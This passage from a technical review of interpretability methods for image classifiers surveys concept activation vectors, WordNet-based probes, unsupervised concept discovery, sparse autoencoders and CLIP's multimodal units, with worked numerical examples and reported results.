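Net2Vec depends on labelled collections such as Broden, but a few dozen example pictures can also define a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the procedure that Räz describes, which separates such pictures from random ones, and called the resulting direction a concept activation vector. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), then calculates how a small step in that direction would change the network's score for a class:

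S = ∇h · v

where ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activity, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. In a layer with two units, suppose the gradient for "zebra" is (0.3, −0.1) and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, so a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. It depends only on the sign, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

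Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test rejected "dotted", which had a misleading high score for pictures of zebras, and kept "striped".

They also tested TCAV on networks where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a prediction, they chose correctly between two options only 52% of the time.

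Abstract concepts are harder to define through examples. When Kim and colleagues used a vector fitted for "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. CEO is a social role, but photographs of CEOs tend to show suits and ties, so the vector at least partly tracked clothing. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers, entangled with other concepts and dependent on where in the picture the concept appears. Position matters because TCAV gives a unit a separate weight for each position in its activation map.

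### HINT and the WordNet hierarchy

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) applies linear classifiers to broad categories from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings. In WordNet, a husky is a canine, a carnivore, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. ImageNet's labels belong to WordNet, so each husky photograph is automatically an example of all these concepts. The networks were trained only on the narrow labels, such as "husky".

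The method has three steps:

1. Find the relevant regions. For each picture, HINT calculates how strongly the score for the picture's own class depends on each value in a layer's activation maps. It combines these gradients across units, scales them from 0 to 1 and keeps the positions that reach 0.5. The other positions count as background.
2. Train a linear classifier for each concept. The classifier receives the activity of all units at one position, and learns to separate positions kept for "mammal", for example, from background and from positions kept for other concepts.
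3. Calculate how much each unit contributes to the classifier, using Shapley values.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a classifier's output for a patch of dog is 0.5 with neither unit A nor unit B, 0.7 with only A, 0.6 with only B and 0.9 with both. Unit A adds 0.2 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.25. Unit B adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its share is 0.15. The shares add up to the whole rise of 0.4. A unit that has no effect alone can still have a high share if it increases the effect of other units.

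With 512 units there are too many possible teams to try, so HINT samples them at random:

φ = Σᵣ | Σᵢ ( L(r; Sᵢ and d) − L(r; Sᵢ) ) | / (M · R)

d is the unit under test, Sᵢ is one of M random teams of other units, and r is one of R positions. L is the output of a classifier retrained with the units outside the team randomised. The vertical bars remove the sign of each position's total, so a high score can mean a unit counts for or against a concept.

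In a late layer of VGG-19, unit 445 contributed more than any other unit to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and was among the top ten for "canine". Units 199 and 445 contributed to both "mammal" and "bird", and units 322 and 347 to both "reptile" and "bird". Unit 199 also contributed to "car", and the "bird" classifier responded to the wheels of cars.

The "mammal" classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.04 in the network's fifth convolutional layer to about 0.8 in the fourteenth. The poor score in the fifth layer is unsurprising because, by the usual receptive-field formula, a value there depends on an image patch only 24 pixels wide, compared with 188 pixels in the fourteenth.

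### Is unit 445 an animal unit?

Unit 445 is a good candidate for a broad category, but the four concepts it contributes to most (carnivore, mammal, vertebrate and animal) are nested. A unit that responded to dogs' faces would help with all four, particularly given ImageNet's many dog breeds. Unit 445's contribution to "bird" is better evidence for a broader role, though it could be responding to eyes, which dogs and birds both have. Its response to beetles, carp and frogs would be more informative.

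Wang and colleagues tested HINT's choice of units by locating birds in a separate collection of photographs. They trained "animal" classifiers on the units with the highest Shapley values, or on the same number of random units, and counted how often the predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU above 50%:

| Network | Best 10% of units | Random 10% | Best 80% of units | Random 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
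| VGG-16 | 66.6% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 4.7% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| Inception v3 | 49.0% | 14.2% | 56.2% | 53.0% |

The Shapley values clearly identified useful units in ResNet-50 and Inception v3, but in VGG-16 a random tenth of the units did almost as well. Locating a bird is also a weak test of "animal", because a classifier that responded to any prominent object would often find the bird.

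Another experiment suggests that much of what the "bird" classifier used may have been local shape. Wang and colleagues altered 300 pictures of things other than birds so that VGG-19 classified them as birds, then applied the classifier to them. Most of the regions it marked contained pointed shapes. A new classifier trained on those regions located real birds 64.3% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original.

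### From a unit's pictures to a category

Concept Induction also uses a large hierarchy, but it starts from a unit and searches for the category that best describes that unit. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues applied it to a ResNet50V2 that they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, streets and skyscrapers. They studied a layer of 64 units close to the output, where each unit produces one number per picture.

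For each unit, they made one set of pictures that produced at least 80% of its highest activation and another set that produced at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in these pictures, and the researchers matched the objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. A program then searched for a class, or a combination of classes, that applied to the first set and not to the second. It ranked the candidates by coverage:

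coverage = (activating pictures that fit + non-activating pictures that do not fit) / all pictures

All the winning labels had a coverage above 0.96, but this means little if few pictures activate the unit. With 10 activating and 990 non-activating pictures, a label that fits none of them would still have a coverage of 0.99.

Dalal and colleagues tested each label on new pictures from a Google image search. Fourteen units had never responded to any picture. Of the other 50, only 20 responded to at least 80% of the new pictures for their label. The unit labelled "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999 but responded to none of the new pictures for its label.

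They then tested the 20 successful labels on further pictures with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all activations and checks whether those for the label's pictures rank higher than the rest. The activations for the label's pictures ranked higher for 19 of the 20 units at the 5% significance level. The exception was the "building" unit, which responded to 81% of building pictures and 73% of others. The "crosswalk" unit responded to 91% of crosswalk pictures and 29% of others, with mean activations of 4.17 and 0.67.

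A significant difference does not make a unit selective. The "central reservation" unit responded to 96% of pictures of central reservations in the first test, but also to 85% of other pictures. However, only 2.9% of the other pictures activated it above 60% of its maximum.

Most of the successful labels named concrete things, such as "skyscraper", "night table" and "shower stall, cistern", even though the hierarchy includes many broad classes. When GPT-4 was given the object lists instead, it proposed broader labels such as "street scene" and "bathroom", and 27 units passed the 80% test. But these labels are close to the scene names the network was trained to output, so they are weak evidence that it formed broader categories of its own.

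### A decodable concept may be unused

The main objection to fitting a classifier is that it can identify a concept that the network itself may not use. In the layer that Dalal and colleagues studied, linear classifiers that used all 64 units identified pictures of paper towels with 91.7% accuracy and pictures of nuts with 92.3%. The network had only learned to name ten scenes, so it probably doesn't need a concept of nuts, but pictures of nuts differ from other pictures in many ways that a classifier can use.

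The same could be true of "animal". Suppose a layer has separate units for fur, feathers, scales and eyes. A classifier trained with the label "animal" can give each a positive weight, and the weighted sum will detect most animals. The network itself may never compute that sum. Its later layers could use fur to choose between dog breeds and feathers to choose between birds, without treating dogs and birds as the same kind of thing. HINT measures which units its classifiers need, but this does not show whether VGG-19 combines them this way.

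In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a related problem in a VGG-16 trained to classify skin lesions. They added the image of a microscope lens to some test pictures. This artefact was absent from the training data, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. As they made the artefact more common in pictures of melanoma, a linear classifier's importance score for it rose to 12% of the total for 18 concepts, about twice what it would be if all the concepts scored equally. The score reflected a correlation in the test pictures. In the same way, a classifier for "animal" could rely on grass if most of its animal pictures were taken outdoors.

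Their own method, ICON, estimates how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the correct class. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artefact. ICON handles correlations between the concepts on its list, but it doesn't change the network's activity to test whether the output depends on a concept.

Relations raise the same difficulty. In *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* (2024), Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo looked up relations between unit labels in a knowledge graph, such as "a wheel is part of a bicycle". They counted a relation as probably learned if both units were among the ten most active for pictures that showed it. Only 8% of the candidate relations for whole classes met their criteria on one dataset, and 2% on another. Even those that did show only that two units were active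 together, which would happen in any network that detected wheels and bicycles separately.

### Controls for a broad category

One control is to leave some species out of the "animal" classifier's training examples. If the classifier has only added up fur, feathers and scales, it should miss a frog when trained without amphibians. A stricter control also leaves those species out of the network's training data. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) trained networks directly on broad labels using some subclasses, then tested them on others, much like teaching "dog" with poodles and terriers and testing with Dalmatians. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. People's accuracy fell only slightly, though they had the easier task of choosing between two groups at a time.

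Retraining only the last layer on the new subclasses restored part of the lost accuracy, so the earlier layers had probably not captured everything the new subclasses shared with the old ones. Santurkar and colleagues had also removed WordNet categories whose members look unlike each other, such as "covering", which includes umbrellas and roofs. The networks therefore lost accuracy even on categories whose members look somewhat alike.

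The same control applies to number. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear boundary can separate the values of a concept even when the concept has no single consistent direction, and examines whether such structure carries over between pictures that look nothing alike. For example, a direction that separates three dots from four might not separate three buses from four.

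Training a classifier on random labels tests whether it is too flexible. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a version from language research, in which each word receives an arbitrary label. If a classifier learns these labels as easily as real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. This risk is considerable for HINT. By Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem, a linear classifier with 512 weights can perfectly separate about three quarters of all two-way groupings of 1,000 points in general position, so if each ImageNet class were a single point, most arbitrary groupings of the classes would be learnable. Real classes are clouds of points, which are harder to separate, but a high score for "animal" should still be compared with scores for random groups of classes.

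*Hypernym Bias* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for the output of a ResNet-50 during training. When animals were divided into two WordNet groups, the network reached 95% relative accuracy after 6 passes through the training pictures, compared with 46 passes for two random groups. With seven groups, it took 20 and 109 passes. The network evidently learns broad distinctions well before it can tell individual classes apart. However, members of a WordNet group also tend to look more alike than members of a random group. A better control would group animals that look alike but belong to different biological categories, such as whales with fish and bats with birds.

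Neither control shows that the network uses the category, which requires intervention. One approach, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* attributes to Elazar and colleagues, is to find a concept's direction and remove it from the activity:

a′ = a − (a · v) v

The new activity a′ has no component along v, and any change in the model's performance indicates how much it relied on that component. This step matters because information can be decodable from activity that has little or no effect on a model's output, as studies of other kinds of network have found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined features in a language model that a truth classifier relied on. Removing those that also influenced the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of its answers, while removing an equal number that mattered only to the classifier changed 6%. In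 vision transformers trained to count, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the count could be decoded accurately from the final layer's object patches, but these patches had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, object patches influenced the answer although the count was hard to decode from them.

The right direction to remove is not obvious. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many classifiers can be equally accurate while picking out different directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) explains that the best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the direction in which the activity moves when the concept appears. Suppose unit 1 responds to animals and to bright backgrounds, and unit 2 responds only to bright backgrounds. The best animal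 detector subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding an animal to the picture changes only unit 1, so the activity moves along (1, 0).

This can make TCAV give a wrong result. If the score for some class falls as unit 2 rises and does not depend on unit 1, a step along (1, −1) raises the score, so TCAV would show that "animal" matters to the class, even though adding an actual animal would not change the score. Repeating the test with new random pictures would not expose the error, because the detector would subtract the background each time.

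Removing an "animal" direction, like ablating an animal unit, should mainly make the network confuse animals with objects rather than with other animals. This should also hold for species that were not used to find the direction, and removing a direction fitted to a random group of species should not have the same effect.

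## Discovering concepts from combinations of units without labels

Net2Vec, TCAV and HINT can find a concept only if someone has already thought of it. Other methods first split a layer's activity into parts, which people then name. The parts are usually directions or groups of similar activity, not single units. One reason is that a unit may respond to several unrelated things, which a theory called superposition explains.

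### More features than units

A feature is anything a network keeps track of, such as whether a wheel is present. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but a third fits if the directions may overlap. Suppose that a car produces the activity (1, 0), a dog (0, 1) and a church (0.7, 0.7). Three units in the next layer, each followed by ReLU, can tell them apart:

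| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Car: unit 1 − unit 2 | Dog: unit 2 − unit 1 | Church: unit 1 + unit 2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Church | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Car and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to cars and churches, and unit 2 to dogs and churches, so both are polysemantic. The next layer can tell the three things apart when only one is present, but it mistakes a car and a dog together for a church. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that signal-processing methods can in principle recover sparse features from the overlapping activity.

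Polysemantic units do not prove superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that single units may be polysemantic even in a network with random weights, while superposition concerns what a whole layer has learned. A unit may also look polysemantic because people have missed what the images that activate it have in common, as with the unit that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, all of which have vertical rails.

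A concept can also involve several units without being in superposition. A layer could have one unit for red and another for circles, and represent a red circle by activating both, so that each unit still has a single meaning. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* calls this composition.

### Grouping pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which looks for the concepts that a network uses to recognise one class. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception v3, a convolutional network. For each class, the procedure is as follows:

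1. Cut 50 pictures of the class into segments of similar pixels, at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 segments per picture). Large segments may contain whole objects, and small ones only a texture.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of the network's input and record the activity it causes in a late layer.
3. Group the segments that cause similar activity, and discard any that fit their group poorly. Each group is a candidate concept.
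4. Calculate each group's TCAV score for the class.

About 30 people tested the results. They correctly picked the odd one out of six pictures 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. They also judged ACE's groups "more meaningful" than random segments 95.6% of the time. But when they described a group in one word, only about 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". People evidently agreed more about which segments belonged together than about what the segments represented.

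For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important and the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers checked. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

Another test used pictures made by scattering segments from a class's four most important concepts at random over a blank background. The network classified more than 40% of these pictures correctly for over half of the classes, and more than 80% for 20 classes. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time. Like the BagNet experiments, this suggests that the network often relies on the right parts being present, regardless of how they are arranged.

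ACE is poorly suited to abstract concepts, because Ghorbani and colleagues require the examples of a concept to be "perceptually similar". In practice, ACE groups image segments by the network's activity, so it could in principle group herons with carp if the network responded to them similarly. But ACE processes one class at a time, so it never compares segments of herons with segments of carp.

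ACE's segments, like Network Dissection's masks, can only capture concepts that have a location in the image. A segment with two matching teapots would probably be placed in a group that people would name "teapots" rather than "same".

### Links between concepts in different layers

ACE examines a single layer, whereas *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) traces how the concepts in one layer contribute to those in later layers. VCC segments pictures according to the network's activity, so its segments grow with depth. They cover about 4% of the picture in ResNet-50's first stage and 48% in its last, while ACE's segments cover about 2% at every stage.

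To measure a link, the researchers find a concept vector for the earlier concept, as in TCAV. For each segment of the later concept, they then test whether a small step along this vector would bring the later layer's activity closer to the centre of the later concept's group. The strength of the link is the share of segments for which it would.

In VGG-16, concepts for wheels and for asphalt contribute to a later concept that the researchers call "wheel on the road". In GoogLeNet, concepts for bird parts, branches and leaves lead to one group for blue jays and another for other jays. The method can also help explain errors. When ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw, it had processed the wheels and handlebars as parts of a tricycle but the folding hood as part of a rickshaw.

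Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer of three networks, two convolutional and one a transformer. The number of concepts per class peaked at about 20 roughly a third of the way through the network, then fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. This fits the familiar account of parts combining into objects. One of the concepts, "wheel on the road", may not represent the relation "on", because a group of units that detects wheels next to asphalt would look the same. A group that represented "on" would also respond to a cup on a table, but the method would not test this because it builds a separate set of concepts for each class.

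### Splitting activity into parts

Clustering puts each segment in one group, even if it shows both a wheel and asphalt. Matrix factorisation instead describes activity as a sum of parts. A common version, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates a table of activity A as

A ≈ Z Dᵀ

where Z and D contain no negative numbers. Each row of A gives the activity of a layer's units for one piece of a picture, each column of D is a direction, and Z records how much of each direction each piece contains. Suppose that a layer has three units, and that the directions are (1, 1, 0) for wheels and (1, 0, 1) for asphalt. A piece with the activity (3, 2, 1) then contains two parts wheel and one part asphalt. The method needs activity without negative values, which is the case for any layer that ends in ReLU, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes.

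Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply this factorisation to square crops of images. In their best-known example, a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". CRAFT traced the error to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". The network had probably learned the second from images of people clearing snow. CRAFT can also search earlier layers for the parts of a concept, which makes its results more specific rather than more abstract. The supplement to the published version, *CRAFT* (2023), acknowledges that some concepts are hard to name, which may lead to confirmation bias. The astronaut example illustrates this problem, since "padded trousers" would describe the second concept at least as well as "ski pants".

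In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues say they think CRAFT's random crops produce confusing concepts. Their method, ABC, crops the regions where a convolutional network is most active. In a test with 216 people, participants matched a picture to the right group of pictures 94.9% of the time for ABC and 69.3% for CRAFT. ABC may have scored higher partly because it merges similar concepts, which removes some of the hardest choices. It also discards a concept as noise if the network's activity differs too much across the concept's pictures. This makes the remaining concepts clearer but could remove a broad concept whose instances share only a small part of their activity.

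In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023) used singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions along which activity varies most, and kept those that most influenced a class's score. In Inception v3, the main direction for "police van" responded to tyres and police lettering but also to dogs' chests. They grouped the pictures with the highest values along this direction and replaced it with two new directions, one for the police logo and one for dog fur.

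The method also split another direction into separate ones for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Splitting is useful when a direction mixes unrelated things, but it could also break up an abstract concept. If a direction for "animal" had herons, carp and beetles among its top pictures, the method might replace it with three narrower directions. The pictures within each group would look more alike, but no single direction would represent "animal".

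### Are directions clearer than units?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and used CRAFT to find ten directions in the activity of the unit's layer. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. Participants then took the same kind of test as in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. They chose between two new pictures, with nine strong and nine weak pictures as references.

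In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer without recognising any pattern. If the weak pictures showed monkeys, for example, they could simply choose the new picture without a monkey. For the other two experiments, the researchers tried to match the categories of the weak pictures to those of the strong ones, using broader WordNet categories where necessary. The table gives the share of correct answers from the 392 people who completed the experiments properly:

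| Network | Weak pictures matched by category | Units | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The advantage of four to nine points is substantial, since guessing would give 50%, and it was larger in later layers. The networks' outputs were also at least as sensitive to the directions as to the units, so the directions are less likely to be patterns that don't affect the outputs.

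This is good evidence that directions are clearer than units, but not that they are more abstract. Colin and colleagues measured whether people could recognise a common visual pattern. If a unit responds to both cats' faces and car fronts, and a direction responds only to cats' faces, people will do better with the direction because its concept is narrower. They could do worse with a direction for "animal" than with one for "dog's muzzle", because they would have to think of the category instead of just comparing the pictures.

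The category matching also suggests that few of the units represented very broad concepts. For 79 of the 80 ResNet-50 units, the researchers found suitable pictures that activated them weakly after going at most four steps up the WordNet hierarchy, which is the distance from "beagle" to "canine". If a unit had responded strongly to every animal, its weakest pictures would have included no canines, and the search would probably have failed. However, many of the units came from early layers, where units for very broad concepts would be surprising anyway.

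### Sparse autoencoders

The factorisations above usually look for a few directions in pictures of one class. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from pictures of every kind, and could therefore find a concept that several classes share. It is a small second network that approximates a layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f, which cannot be negative, is the strength of that feature in the picture. An encoder calculates the strengths by taking weighted sums of the activity and applying ReLU. Training adjusts both the encoder and the directions to minimise

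(squared error of the approximation) + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily.

Suppose that an autoencoder has learned the three directions from the earlier example: (1, 0) for cars, (0, 1) for dogs and (0.7, 0.7) for churches. It can reproduce the activity (0.7, 0.7) either as 0.7 car plus 0.7 dog, with strengths that add up to 1.4, or as 1 church. The penalty is lower for the church, because its strength is only 1. This is how the method can separate more features than there are units. But it can also wrongly represent a car and a dog together as a church. Their activity is (1, 1) and the correct strengths add up to 2, while a church with a strength of about 1.43 gives the same activity at a lower penalty.

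In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The autoencoders had two to eight features for every unit they were trained on. Gorton compared pictures from ten levels of each feature's activation, not only the strongest.

Earlier researchers could not categorise one unit, which the autoencoder split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns. It split another unit, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, into a feature for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries. Researchers had already found units for curves at many angles, and the autoencoder found features for some of the missing angles.

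The clearest example is a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation plus a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This supports the idea that the unit mixed two features, but it also shows that the result depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

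Gorton describes the examples as an early report and does not claim to show systematically how common they are. The features are also about as concrete as features can be, since early layers have small receptive fields. A feature for "boundary" is more general than one for "fur boundary", but all boundaries look alike at that scale.

Later layers matter more for abstract concepts, but there is less evidence about those layers in convolutional networks. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examines later layers of the same network, but concentrates on which of the network's parallel branches carry each feature and leaves automatic interpretation for future work. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examines the final stage of a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, trained to classify aircraft.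 A network trained only on aircraft probably would not learn a category as broad as "vehicle".

### Rediscovering labelled concepts in transformers

Much of the recent work on images uses vision transformers instead. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on DINOv3, a self-supervised transformer. They checked whether its features matched labels it had not seen, from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects.

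For each label, the researchers found the feature that matched it best and calculated its average precision, which is 1 if every patch with the label activates the feature more than any other patch does. The table compares the autoencoder with three older ways of splitting up activity:

| Method | Mean average precision | Labels for which average precision reached 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.03 | 2.6% |
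| Principal components | 0.09 | 7.9% |
| Matrix factorisation, only strengths non-negative | 0.09 | 7.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.22 | 26.4% |

The autoencoder did best, but about three quarters of the labels had no feature that reached 0.3. Some of its lead over principal components may come from having many more features. Clustering did worst with as many groups as the autoencoder had features, though it could assign each patch to only one group. The labels are mostly concrete, such as "person" and "toilet", so these scores measure how well the method recovers objects.

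In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) added two controls when studying DINOv2 (another self-supervised transformer) and CLIP. They subtracted the score of an autoencoder with random weights, because a larger dictionary (the set of learned directions) is more likely to match a label by chance. They also generated pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped, and checked whether the matching features changed as expected.

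Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to these changes. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size. A similar pair of pictures for "animal" could show a real frog in one and a plastic frog of the same shape and colour in its place in the other, though a transformer or convolutional network might be unable to distinguish them.

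### Why broad features split into narrow ones

A dictionary's size affects how general its features are. An autoencoder with more features may divide one concept among several of them, which researchers call feature splitting. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, "striped belly" splits into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. A "bird" feature might respond to every bird except penguins because a separate feature responds to penguins.

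The penalty on strengths can keep a broad category out of the dictionary even if the network represents it. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have directions at right angles, and the activity for a dog is one step along each. Two separate features reproduce this activity with strengths that add up to 2, while a single feature along the diagonal reproduces it with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours one combined feature for dogs, another for birds and another for fish. If the dictionary has room for all of them, the separate "animal" feature may disappear.

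With a small dictionary, the autoencoder cannot give every kind of animal its own feature, so a shared one becomes more useful. But a broad feature in a small dictionary could also merge several things that the network represents separately. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether the network has the concept "animal" just from the absence of such a feature in a large dictionary or its presence in a small one.

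Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to learn both broad and detailed features. During training, the first few features must approximate the network's activity on their own, then a larger set must do so, and so on. This encourages the early features to capture what many pictures have in common and the later ones to capture details. When Beattie and colleagues used this method on DINOv3, the share of labels with an average precision of at least 0.3 rose from 26.4% to 40.5%. The autoencoder used only 6.5 features per patch on average, compared with 379 before, and approximated the activity much less accurately. An autoencoder can therefore match human labels better while preserving less of what the network represents.

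Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, proved when features can separate a concept exactly. A feature with a ReLU responds on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can separate a concept only if such a boundary has all the concept's instances on one side and everything else on the other. Requiring several features to be active together can define a region with flat sides, but that region includes every point between any two of its members. If dogs lie at (1, 0), birds at (0, 1) and soft toys at (0.5, 0.5), any such region that contains the dogs and the birds also contains the toys.

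Requiring more features to be active together would not help in this case. A rule that accepts either a dog feature or a bird feature would work, and a later layer can compute that rule by adding the two features. The proof therefore limits one way of reading a dictionary, not what the network can represent. It suggests that researchers who look for a single "animal" feature, or for features that are all active for every animal, could miss a category that the network represents with alternative features.

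### Concepts that vary along a curve

Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature has a fixed direction and varies only in strength, but some concepts vary in other ways. The orientation of a curve, for instance, returns to its starting point after a full turn, so a position on a circle is a natural way to represent it. Representing that position takes at least two directions, which could be two units that give the cosine and sine of the angle.

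In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such concepts in a transformer language model. The model's activity for the days of the week forms a loop, and moving it along the loop from Wednesday towards Thursday changes the model's answers smoothly. An autoencoder can represent a loop with a small group of features that are active together, or it can divide the loop among features that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, in which some stretches have several redundant features and the overall shape is hard to recognise from any one feature.

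Gorton's curve features may be an example of the second arrangement in a convolutional network, since each responds to a limited range of angles. Someone who looked at them one by one would find many curve detectors and could miss that they form a single system for orientation. They could miss a system for number in the same way if one feature responded to about three things, another to about five and another to about eight.

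Bhalla and colleagues try to recover these systems by grouping features that are active together unusually often or rarely. This approach is promising for orientation, where neighbouring features overlap, but broad categories are harder. Features for herons and carp are rarely active at the same position in a picture, and the same is true of features for herons and teapots, so their patterns of activity alone may not show which pair belongs to the category "animal".

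## Training with captions or labelled concepts

Captions can train a network to connect a person's face with the person's written name, which object labels rarely do. Researchers can also train particular units to respond to concepts they chose in advance.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which several of the labelling methods use to compare phrases with pictures, has one network that turns a picture into a vector and another that does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million pairs of pictures and accompanying texts from the internet. To collect them, they searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

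In each training step, CLIP receives 32,768 pictures and their texts and has to work out which belong together. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the vectors for picture i and text j, the loss for picture i is

loss = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

where τ is a number that starts at 0.07 and that training adjusts. The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the correct text. With only two texts, a similarity of 0.30 for the correct one and 0.20 for the other would give a probability of 81% and a loss of 0.21. Training also applies the same formula in the other direction, from each text to all the pictures.

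A photograph of an actor dressed as Spider-Man, a page from a Spider-Man comic and a poster with the character's name on it are all likely to have "Spider-Man" in their captions. The picture network can match all three to their captions by producing similar vectors for them, so this loss rewards representing the character similarly regardless of how he is depicted. It does not specify which units should respond to Spider-Man, or whether any single unit should.

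Five of the original eight CLIP models use a convolutional network to process images. One of them, RN50x4, is a modified ResNet-50 that uses about four times as much computation. An ordinary ResNet-50 ends by averaging each activation map into one number. CLIP replaces this step with attention pooling, which takes weighted averages with weights that depend on the image.

### Units for Spider-Man, surprise and finance

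In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, which has about 2,560 units. For each unit, they looked at feature visualisations, the pictures that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the other 6%.

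Unit 244 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". For comparison, the researchers chose a unit for people in GoogLeNet. It responded to photographed faces, but not significantly to drawn faces or text. Other units in CLIP combine things that look equally unlike each other:

| Unit | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Smiles, the word "joy" |
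| Surprise | Shocked faces, even if mostly covered, and "OMG!" |
| Yellow | Yellow things, the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| A region of the world | Place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife, the region's position on an unlabelled map |
| Finance | Piggy banks, the characters "$$$" |

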